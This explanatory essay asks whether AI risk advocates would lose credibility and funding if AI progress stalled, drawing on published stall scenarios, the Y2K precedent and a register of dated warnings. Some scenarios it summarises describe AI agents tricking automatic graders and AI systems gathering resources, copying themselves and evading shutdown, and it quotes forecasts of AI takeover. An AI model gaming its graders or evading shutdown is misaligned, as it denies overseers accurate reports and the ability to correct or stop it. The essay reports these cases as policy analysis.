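# Loss of credibility and backlash against AI risk advocates if AI progress stalls

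## Scaling stalls and the warnings they would test

AI risk advocates are the researchers, organisations and campaigners who warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and who ask for safeguards. Many of them expect AI models to keep improving quickly, which would leave governments only a few years to prepare. A scaling stall is a period of years when more computing power, data and money bring little improvement in what the best models can do. If a stall began after years of urgent warnings, advocates could lose public trust, along with some of the money, public bodies and laws their warnings helped bring about. They might then struggle to raise the alarm again if progress resumed.

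AI progress has not stalled as of December 2026, so this discussion of a stall is hypothetical. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that the capabilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. According to the philosopher Dan Williams, that time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024 (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026). METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of one leading developer, Anthropic, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes (*METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold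 Since October 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### How scaling works and why it could stop

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through training data. Researchers found that models improve predictably when developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power (or "compute") used in training. These patterns are called scaling laws, and developers have invested heavily in the expectation that they will hold. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, reports that since 2010 the number of parameters in the leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year, the amount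 of training data 2.6-fold and training compute more than fourfold.

Since 2024 developers have also trained models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding reasoning that reaches the right answer, and let them use more compute on each question. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how far the gains carry over to work in which success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A stall might show up first in that kind of work.

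Scaling laws summarise past results, and nothing guarantees they will hold for models far larger than today's. Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways they might fail. Some experts think models mostly memorise and interpolate, in which case models could reach a limit that more data would not overcome. Other researchers dispute this and find signs of genuine abstraction. Electricity supply may start to limit the growth of training runs around 2030. The cost of compute for a leading model also grew by a factor of 2.8 each year from 2015 to 2024, and investors will pay for it only while they expect a return.

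Hobbs and colleagues concluded that nobody could rule out a stall before 2030, and they declined to put a probability on it. Their paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and describes a stall in which progress largely halts after 2025. The results of 2026 have made that scenario out of date. A stall that began now would start from a much higher level, with models already able to do considerable harm if misused, which affects how much of the advocates' case would survive.

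### Stalls, perceived stalls and falling investment

People use "AI has stalled" for several different situations. In a scaling stall, the inputs keep growing but the best models hardly improve. The term applies only after years of weak returns across the leading developers, so one disappointing product or a quiet half-year is not enough to establish a stall.

A perceived stall is a period in which influential people believe progress has stopped, whether or not it has. The closest recent example came after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5 in August 2025. People can sincerely believe this because most of them judge AI by how it handles their own work and never look at a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated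 tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive, but a minister or newspaper editor who sees only everyday use could easily decide that the charts were hype.

Investment can also fall while capability keeps growing. The think tank CFG (the Centre for Future Generations) estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms multiply its effect by about three, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. If a financial crash froze computing power at its present level, the threefold yearly gain from algorithms could in principle continue, and progress would slow a lot but not stop. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues list the strength of that dependence among their uncertainties.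 Such a crash could happen without a technical failure. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes inflated company valuations alongside real breakthroughs and substantial revenue.

A scaling stall would delay the danger that advocates warned about, so losing safeguards might do little damage for some years. In a perceived stall, advocates could lose just as much standing while the danger kept growing. Falling investment lies somewhere between these two cases, but a public angry about a burst bubble may not distinguish between people who promised that AI would bring riches and people who warned about it.

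### Who gives the warnings and what they could lose

Researchers give the warnings scientific authority. Some, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are pioneers of the field whose reputations rest on decades of other work. A failed forecast would hurt their credibility as forecasters more than their standing as scientists. Younger researchers who have built their careers on AI risk have less other work to support their reputations.

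Campaign groups turn the concern into public demands. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Such groups depend on donations and attention, which both tend to increase when a problem seems urgent.

The leaders of AI laboratories warn about a technology they sell, and critics already suspect that some of their warnings are marketing. A stall would strengthen that suspicion, but its political effects might benefit the laboratories. Frontier-model rules, meaning laws and binding duties aimed at the developers of the most capable general AI models, take time and money to comply with, and a government that no longer worried about catastrophe might relax some of them.

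Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Because of this testing, a careful institute might well be among the first to document a stall. But ministers created and funded these institutes because they expected models to become dangerous, so an institute could lose funding, staff, access to unreleased models and any legal powers because of forecasts that its own staff never made.

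Advocates would enter a stall with some credibility, at least on the question of capability. Williams recalls that superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance in a 2022 tournament of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. He contrasts this with a scenario for the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021, and which has held up surprisingly well. It is unclear how long such credibility would last through several years of little progress.

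### From a dated warning to a slow response

The usual story about a stall and its political consequences runs through five stages:

1. Advocates issue a warning with a date attached, or one that the public hears as dated.
2. Progress stalls, and the date passes without a catastrophe.
3. Officials, donors, journalists and voters trust the advocates less.
4. Governments and donors cut money for safety work, and legislators weaken or drop frontier-model rules.
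5. Progress resumes, and society responds slowly, because people discount new warnings and fewer staff and legal powers remain.

In the final stage, advocates would have to remobilise, winning back the attention, money, staff and legal powers they had lost. The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings because of earlier false alarms, would also harm them at this stage. Researchers who study storm warnings disagree about how strong this effect is, or whether it appears at all.

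Each stage sounds natural once the previous one has happened, which makes the whole story too easy to believe. If each of the four steps from one stage to the next had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of getting from the first stage to the last would be about 24 per cent. A scenario in which all five stages occur may still be worth writing, but it needs an argument for every step.

Funding and regulation could also shrink without any loss of trust in the advocates. CFG expects that if AI progress slows, governments will feel less urgency and take weaker action, mostly national or regional rules with an occasional high-level international agreement. An official might think the advocates honest and competent and still move funding to a more immediate problem, which would be reasonable if the danger really had receded.

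If governments had only lost their sense of urgency during a stall, fresh evidence of dangerous capabilities could restore it fairly quickly once progress resumed. If they had stopped believing the people who bring such evidence, they would give the same test results less weight. Falling budgets during a stall would therefore not by themselves show that the advocates had lost credibility, and a scenario should make clear which of the two losses is meant.

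### Why a missing catastrophe is ambiguous

A false alarm is a warning whose event does not occur in the period the warning named. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) describes the standard way weather forecasters count them. Forecasters classify each case by whether they issued a warning and whether the event occurred, which makes it a hit, a false alarm, a missed event or an all-clear. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm even if a tornado arrives outside the forecast time or place, and by some estimates about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

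By the same rule, a warning of AI catastrophe by a certain year would become a false alarm if no catastrophe had happened by then. That alone would not show whether the advocates were wrong about the danger, for instance because models of this kind never develop the abilities the warning assumed, or were only early. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of the change that advocates expect, not its direction. A five-year stall would be strong evidence about speed, but much weaker evidence about what very capable systems would do if someone eventually built them.

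A warning may also have given a probability for an event that then did not happen. If an advocate gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years and a sceptic gives 1 per cent, ten years without one have a probability of 90 per cent on the advocate's view and 99 per cent on the sceptic's. By Bayes' rule, an observer who started out thinking each equally likely to be right should become only slightly less confident in the advocate, going from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

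A stall can count much more heavily against a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Suppose the advocate had also given an 80 per cent chance that AI would match human experts at most work within those ten years, and the sceptic had given 20 per cent. If AI fell short, the observer's confidence in the advocate's timeline should drop from 50 to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on them. Ten quiet years are weak evidence against a modest probability of disaster but strong evidence against a confident timeline. Listeners who heard the two as a single claim would lose confidence in the warning because the forecast had failed.

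Finally, people may have heeded the warning in time. Successful preparation prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary, so observers conclude that the danger was never serious, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The forecasters' four boxes don't cover this case because taking shelter doesn't prevent a tornado. Engineers who act on a warning about a machine, however, may prevent the accident.

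The standard example is the Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and the date passed with only minor faults. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary, but by then few people were listening. The online magazine Slate recalled in 2009 that television commentators had quickly decided the country had been duped, and that those who had worried seemed more eager to forget the affair than to find out what the money had achieved.

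Critics of the Y2K effort may have had a point. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a sceptic since before the date, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head guessed that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Yet Italy came through about as well as the countries that had criticised it. The Senate committee was somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that countries starting late had copied the repairs of others and had done more in the last two months than anyone noticed. Quiggin answered that if copying late and cheaply worked so well, Australia should have done the same.

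He also pointed to the incentive to recommend expensive repairs. Someone who did so could credit the repairs with a quiet New Year, while someone who had recommended waiting risked the blame for any failure. In *Y2K*, a later reflection, Quiggin says sceptics like himself earned "vindication, but no credit". Governments ended programmes within months, although they had planned to run them for years.

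If AI progress stalled, advocates would find it harder to argue that their warnings had worked. In a scaling stall, the catastrophe fails to arrive mainly because the models never become capable enough, and no safeguard deserves credit for that. The argument is stronger for harms within reach of existing models, such as help with cyberattacks, which tests and restrictions may have prevented. Even there, advocates would need to point to a developer or country that took few precautions and suffered for it. If those who took few precautions had fared just as well as everyone else, sceptics would have the stronger case.

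## Starting from the published stall scenarios

Several published scenarios of a stall in AI progress can serve as a starting point. A scenario here is a story about a plausible future that planners use to test policies, and it usually comes without an estimate of how likely it is. In the published stall scenarios, share prices fall sharply, companies' reputations suffer, and governments sometimes fail to notice when progress resumes. None of them describes AI risk advocates losing the public's trust. That idea comes from a handful of essays and forum posts, written mostly by people in the AI policy and safety community.

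### How progress stops, and how completely

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for CFG, presents five scenarios, one of them a stall called "The Plateau". In it, developers use up the good text on the internet, and synthetic data, which models generate for training, is expensive and helps little. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, lose track of long jobs. Developers train them with automatic graders, and the agents learn to trick the grader without mastering the task. Businesses adopt AI slowly, a trade war raises costs, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has flattened. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, gambles on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. The scenario has two endings. The run brings only modest gains in "A Bright Winter" and succeeds in "Decentralised Mayhem".

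The British government's science advisers have published two sets of scenarios. Officials prepared the older set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. In its stall scenario, "AI Disappoints", companies delay prominent products because of accuracy problems, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing so fast that they cause a brief financial crisis in 2025. No such crisis happened that year, but a writer could still use the mechanism with a later date.

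The newer set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), includes two slowdown scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because compute, specialised data and current model designs all reach limits. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, while businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In "Slow Burn", credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030.

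The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario describes the most complete stop. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. They suppose that in 2030 the best models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. By February 2026 the best models had already reached 12-hour tasks, according to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites.

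Most of these scenarios are milder than a scaling stall. In both of the 2026 British slowdowns, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Even the lowest capability score in that set represents systems well beyond those of 2026. In "Decentralised Mayhem", progress stalls for less than a year before FrontierAI's run succeeds. "A Bright Winter" is closer to a scaling stall, with little progress at the frontier from late 2026 to early 2029. A writer who wants stagnation to last several years, long enough for officials to change their minds about the people who warned them, will have to lengthen every timeline here except the OECD's.

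### Who the public is angry with

"A Bright Winter" depicts hardly any anger. AI shares plunge after FrontierAI's chief executive makes a stray remark about a new "AI winter", the field's name for past periods when funding and interest dried up. Some start-ups fold and others turn to consulting, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and digital companions.

Özcan and colleagues mention in passing that nobody in their scenario uses AI to make a new bioweapon, because specialised models still can't simulate the necessary mutations and new international protocols have made the biological supply chain more secure. The second reason is a small example of the preparedness paradox. They don't say whether the public thanks the people who called for those precautions, mocks them or has forgotten them.

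In "Decentralised Mayhem", criminals use freely available agents to attack retailers, logistics companies and local governments, and protests break out in major capitals. The outrage falls on "the entire AI sector", because few people distinguish companies that publish their models from companies that keep them closed. The protesters are angry because AI has harmed them, and advocates could fairly reply that they had predicted the harm. This ending therefore gives little support to a story in which the public decides that the warnings were hype.

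"AI Disappoints" comes closer to that story, but its targets are the companies, which the media ridicule for over-promising. Some firms stop telling customers that their products use AI. Most people lose interest and worry more about climate change. Even so, several prominent cases of misuse lead the public to ask for better regulation and more safety, so people who think AI is overrated may still want rules for it.

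In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against the use of AI, and public opposition discourages some hospitals, schools and courts from using it. The Government Office for Science describes similar campaigns, along with large protests, in "Transformation Economy", where AI keeps improving and puts many people out of work. In "Open Frontier", progress slows about as much as in "Slow Burn", but public opinion is mixed. The campaigns seem to depend more on how people feel about AI in their lives than on whether AI is still improving.

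A scenario should make clear whether "backlash" means a backlash against AI or against its critics, because the two could push policy in opposite directions. The Centre for Future Generations, in explaining how it built its scenarios, defined a public backlash as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. Many advocates would welcome public opinion like that. The other factors it lists include a global recession, a safety treaty and a widespread belief that AI is conscious, but not trust in the people who give warnings.

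### Safety research with more time and less money

The two British sets of scenarios differ on how a slowdown affects safety research. In "AI Disappoints", the slow pace gives researchers time to make several breakthroughs, and the scenario scores four out of five for safety. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", investment cuts hold safety research back.

Both effects could easily operate at once. If a model stays at the frontier for three years, researchers have longer to study it, but only if somebody is still paying them. The Government Office for Science didn't explain who funds the breakthroughs in "AI Disappoints" after investors leave. The "investment cutbacks" of the 2026 set would presumably affect research inside companies first. A taxpayer-funded safety institute might escape those cuts and lose money later for political reasons. None of the scenarios discusses budgets.

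The two 2026 scenarios also have different results, although cuts constrain research in both. "Slow Burn" scores four out of five for security because defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws about as quickly as attackers exploit them. "Open Frontier" scores only two. In that scenario, attackers can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade shutdown.

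That is close to what many advocates fear, and it happens after progress has slowed. Advocates in "Open Frontier" would have been wrong about the timeline but partly right about the danger. A writer who borrows the 2028 crash from this scenario can't also assume that everyone dismisses the warnings afterwards, unless the public somehow fails to notice the rogue systems.

Safety institutes barely appear in any of these stall scenarios. Özcan and colleagues mention none in "The Plateau", so a reader can't tell whether any institute has kept its staff or closed. They do name the UK AI Security Institute in "Diplomacy", where it helps lead the technical work after a widely publicised incident frightens governments into cooperating, but that is a scenario of rapid progress.

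The way the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenarios may explain part of this silence. CFG chose nine yes-or-no factors, which gives 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One factor was whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times as fast. CFG reasoned that if they could not, AI systems would probably be less capable and less autonomous, so making sure that they shared their developers' goals would matter less. This is a sensible way to narrow down a set of scenarios, but a finance ministry looking for savings during a stall could use the same reasoning to cut a safety institute.

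### Tougher rules, weaker rules and no rules

In the CFG scenarios, governments weaken rules when AI succeeds and tighten them when it stalls. In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending, three American companies become so indispensable that they can threaten to leave Europe, and the EU weakens its proposed data rules to keep them. In the stall scenario, "Decentralised Mayhem", the United States, the EU and China respond to a wave of hacking by hurriedly passing matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, less than a tenth of the compute used to train the largest public models in that story. The EU also gives its cybersecurity agency police powers.

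"Silicon Blackmail" shows how rules could weaken for reasons unrelated to failed warnings. It doesn't show that a stall would leave rules intact, because the causes are different in each case. During a stall, companies would be less able to threaten governments, few of which would fear losing access to a product that had stopped improving. But a struggling company could plead that the rules were putting it out of business.

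The Government Office for Science thought that the slowdown in "AI Disappoints" might help countries agree on how to regulate AI, or might lead policymakers to drop the subject. "The Plateau" offers one reason to expect easier agreement. In that scenario, defence analysts conclude that AI won't give either the United States or China a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. A government that expects less from AI gives up less by accepting limits, but it also has less reason to spend months negotiating them.

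The office also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the 2023 scenarios. "AI Disappoints" was their favourite, since people in it still had jobs and society carried on. The participants agreed that safety mattered most, but some thought that in this scenario the country could relax safety and other constraints somewhat to get more out of AI. Others wanted to keep going slowly. Those who would loosen the rules wanted better AI and weren't accusing anyone of raising false alarms, though the sample is tiny and nobody seems to have asked about trust in experts.

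The Government Office for Science deliberately left UK government intervention out of the 2026 scenarios, as it had in 2023, so that officials could test their own policies against each story. "Slow Burn" therefore can't show Parliament weakening a law or a minister closing the AI Security Institute, however likely those events might be. No one abolishes the institute, which helped produce the 2026 set, but that isn't evidence that it would survive. CFG faced no such restriction and invented laws and agencies freely, so its decision not to include a rollback is slightly more informative, though it may simply have found other stories more interesting.

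Hobbs and colleagues write that public caution could hold back AI adoption and development, or that policy could stall development, deliberately or by accident. They don't describe how a stall would affect rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for governments, includes a short version of the same scenario but lists only technical and financial causes.

The published scenarios don't include safety rules as a cause of a stall, though that cause may be the most dangerous one for advocates. If models stop improving for technical reasons, advocates will have made a bad forecast, but if voters come to believe that safety rules ended the boom, they will also blame advocates for lost jobs and savings. Companies would have a strong motive to encourage that belief whether or not it was true.

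A crash could also lead to more regulation. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School urges the US Congress to respond to a crash by remaking the industry. He wants prosecutions for fraud, a new regulatory agency and an AI version of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. He also wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud service and pay for research that companies might stop funding. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* reports that he fears a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust or even the 2008 financial crisis.

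These are proposals, so they show what a supporter of regulation would want, not what Congress would pass. They deal mostly with fraud, market power and workers, so Congress could adopt many of them and still abandon frontier-model rules. Anyone writing a scenario in which regulation increases after the crash therefore needs to specify which kind.

### When progress resumes

"Decentralised Mayhem" gives the fullest account of AI progress restarting. FrontierAI's new system works reliably for much longer than earlier ones, but policymakers treat it as an isolated success. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for open releases, builds a rival. It publishes the model but holds back the software that would turn it into a reliable agent, and it adds protections against malicious retraining. Civil society groups renew their calls for regulation. Governments refuse, because open-weight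 models have become important to public services and let them keep sensitive data at home. In December 2027 a research collective breaks OmniAI's protections without damaging the model. OmniAI urges the world to strengthen its cybersecurity, but few people take the warning seriously.

Özcan and colleagues never connect this reaction to earlier false alarms, although it resembles the cry-wolf effect. The governments have a practical reason to say no. The people who ignore OmniAI might distrust it, lack the money for an upgrade, or doubt a company that is warning about its own product. The episode can illustrate a slow response, but to make it an example of lost credibility, a writer would have to add the earlier warnings and show people remembering them.

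In its outlook to 2040 for the "Slow Burn" scenario, the Government Office for Science suggests that slower progress could leave institutions "surprised" by a sudden breakthrough, perhaps from a new kind of model that depends less on scale. It adds that organisations might instead have had more time to prepare. Again, nobody in the scenario has stopped believing the advocates, since people can be surprised simply because they were paying attention to something else.

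### Where advocates take the blame

*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024), written while Leicht was working for the think tank KIRA, describes how a plateau in AI progress could lead officials to distrust advocates. In this scenario, officials see few new harms during the plateau and lose their appetite for regulation, while companies press them to cut guardrails to revive innovation. Officials also remember the advocates' strong claims and may take the plateau as proof that those claims were false, although Leicht thinks this could be a misreading. They then distrust both the policies that rested on the claims and the advocates themselves, even when the advocates bring new proposals.

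Meanwhile, the potential for sudden progress builds. Chips get cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train in the relevant skills, partly because other industries also want these things. When a new approach arrives, developers can apply all of this to it at once. Leicht imagines the language models of 2024 appearing when compute was a hundred times more cost-efficient. They would have improved and spread much faster, and legislators would have had far less time to assess them. By the time a new approach arrived, people would also be using AI throughout their work, so faults in a new generation would do more damage. Safety methods developed for the old approach might not suit the new one.

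Leicht's argument is clear, but it rests on reasoning, and he cites no earlier technology whose critics lost their standing during a lull and then failed to get a hearing. The build-up of resources he describes also depends on chips and energy improving while AI slumps. Spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 as they built AI infrastructure, according to the Government Office for Science. Because AI investment funds so much of this construction, a slump might slow the trends that would make the restart so fast.

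*What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who expects that people who warned loudly about AI could be "branded as alarmists" after a crash. The post predicts that critics will bring up every failed forecast and say that advocates promised human-level AI by 2030 but the world got only slightly better chatbots. Lobbyists against regulation would then repeat the point. Todd also notes that much of the wealth of AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares, so advocates could lose funding and public sympathy at the same time.

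The same post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, as expecting progress to taper off if AI hasn't radically transformed the economy by the end of the decade. He estimates that the largest training run cost about $3 million to $5 million in 2020 and that the figure rose roughly 300-fold in five years. Another rise of that size would mean a run costing about $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks technology companies couldn't afford. At least one prominent advocate could therefore say during a stall that he had allowed for it, though whether that helped him would depend on how many people had heard that part of his forecast.

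On the forum LessWrong, *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* spreads the blame more widely. It expects the companies to take "a huge reputational hit" because they presented large language models as the route to human-level AI, and it accuses OpenAI of using the danger of AI to excite investors. Leicht's later essay on an AI bubble, *Bubble Politics*, also calls AI developers "arguably most exposed" to a loss of credibility. After a crash, the LessWrong post argues, the public would see all talk of AI risk as "puffery", including warnings from people who never sold anything. Funders and journalists would move on, and talented young people would avoid the field. The post's evidence for a bubble looks weaker now, since it described models as improving only slowly outside coding, but its argument about guilt by association doesn't depend on that evidence.

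All these writers belong to the community whose credibility they are worried about. They know what advocates have told officials in private, so they may see a weakness that outsiders miss. They may also overestimate how closely other people are watching. A safety researcher can lose credibility with an official who has kept the researcher's old memos, but not with a voter who has never heard of the researcher.

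### The scenarios side by side

The table compares the six scenarios (counting the two endings of "The Plateau" separately) with Ramzanali's proposals and the three pieces that discuss advocates at length.

| Scenario or argument | Who gets the blame | Safety work | Rules | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Bright Winter", Özcan and colleagues | Nobody in particular | Biosecurity protocols help; no institute appears | No rollback appears | Investors cautiously return in 2028 |
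| "Decentralised Mayhem", Özcan and colleagues | The entire AI sector | A developer's safeguards fail | Governments refuse new rules, then ban large open models | Policymakers dismiss the breakthrough; few heed a developer's warning |
| "AI Disappoints", Government Office for Science | AI companies, for over-promising | Researchers make breakthroughs | The public wants more; policymakers may agree or lose interest | Possible after 2030 |
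| "Slow Burn", Government Office for Science | Populists oppose the use of AI | Investment cuts constrain research | UK action excluded by design | A breakthrough may surprise institutions |
| "Open Frontier", Government Office for Science | Nobody in particular; opinion is mixed | Investment cuts constrain research | Western rules carry little weight over Chinese systems; UK action excluded | Gradual gains, with transformative AI possible |
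| "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | A possible cause of the stall; effects not covered | Not covered |
| *After the AI Crash* | Companies that committed fraud | Public money for research that companies drop | A new agency and tougher economic rules | Not covered |
| Plateau essay, Leicht | Advocates | Old methods may not suit new systems | Industry presses to cut guardrails | Fast, with little time to prepare |
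| *What happens if we have another AI winter* | Advocates | Donors may have less to give | Policy change becomes harder | Human-level AI may arrive around 2040 |
| *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* | Companies and advocates | Funders and recruits drift away | Not covered | New ideas and risks emerge |

None of the six scenarios includes a backlash against advocates or clearly implies one. Where people are slow to react, the scenario gives another reason or none. The claim that companies take the blame is better supported, but it clearly fits only "Decentralised Mayhem" and "AI Disappoints". In the other four, people object to AI itself, blame nobody in particular or don't appear.

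The scenarios can't establish how likely a backlash is, because they were written to study capabilities, markets and security, and the British teams had ruled out much of the relevant politics. A writer can cite them for a market correction, cuts to safety research or a breakthrough that surprises governments. For lost trust in advocates, the published support is Leicht's reasoning and fears expressed in two forum posts, so the writer will need evidence from elsewhere.

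It would also help to specify whose trust is at stake. The public knows the companies far better than it knows the researchers, so a popular backlash would probably start with the companies. It could then spread to advocates who had worked for them, taken their money or joined them in warning about the same dates. Officials have dealt with advocates directly and could lose trust in them even without public anger. A stall might help some advocates. A researcher who had spent years accusing the companies of recklessness and hype, and had never predicted a date, could gain credibility once newspapers started making the same accusation.

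## Sorting the warnings a stall would count against

AI warnings include forecasts with dates, reports of misuse that has already happened, and general statements with no date. A stall would contradict only some of these, so a scenario in which officials turn on AI risk advocates should specify which claims have failed by then. A writer can work this out with a register of warnings, with one row per claim.

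### Building the register

Each row of the register gives the speaker, the date, the claim, the stated probability, any condition attached to it, and the outcome that would count as a miss. Whoever keeps the register should record that outcome before the deadline passes, because afterwards critics and advocates will each prefer the reading that suits them.

Paul Christiano's warnings show why the details matter. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models with human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a statement he wrote at the time about a risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term", a period with no clear end. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he was more precise and spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover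 he meant that AI systems would be in charge of the world, as humans are today, and that nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible, and that he hoped governments would lower it by slowing development.

Warnings can get stronger as they spread. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes further than the passages he quotes. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identifies Christiano by his board seat, although Christiano had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. A register should use the speaker's own words and note the capacity in which they spoke. It may also be worth recording the best-known headline, since many people will remember only that if the forecast fails.

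Christiano gave more forecasts on a podcast a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also said that if AI progress accelerated rapidly to superintelligence, people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point. This last warning depends on an observable capability rather than on a date.

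Anthropic and its staff made three claims in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, though he considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). The company said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

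In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks (Center for AI Policy, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*). Earlier that year, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes in full.

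| Speaker and date | Claim | Stated probability | Condition | What would count as a miss | Would a stall from 2027 contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "High"; about 50% at full speed | The 50% assumes development continues as rapidly as possible | No takeover by November 2029 | Yes, if the stall lasts and its cause is technical |
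| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About 33% | Development does not slow | No superintelligence by November 2027 | Yes, if its cause is technical |
| Christiano, November 2026 | People lose control during a rapid rise to superintelligence | "Quite likely" | The rapid rise happens | Superintelligence arrives this way and people keep control | No, because the condition is not met |
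| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% | None stated | Humans survive to September 2036 | Not by itself; progress could resume in time |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI developers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | None | None | Evidence that they did not believe it | No |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Elaborate cyberattacks no longer need sophisticated skills | Stated as fact | None | Evidence that the attackers were experts | No |
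| Amodei, July 2023 | AI can help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks | "Substantial risk" | Progress continues in a straight line | Models of 2025 to 2026 lack this ability | No, because the period has ended |
| Signatories, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | None | No event could settle it | No, though it may seem less urgent |

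A five-year stall beginning in early 2027 would clearly refute only Christiano's two dated forecasts. In November 2027, newspapers could report that superintelligence had not arrived, and in November 2029, that no takeover had happened. Hubinger's decade would still have more than four years left when progress resumed.

Even for Christiano's 50 per cent forecast, the cause of the stall matters, because the forecast assumed that development would continue at full speed. If models hit a technical limit while companies spent as much as they could, that assumption held and the forecast failed. If governments forced the companies to slow down, the forecast no longer applied. A financial crash would be harder to classify, because Christiano could fairly say that development had not continued at full speed, and his critics would call that an excuse.

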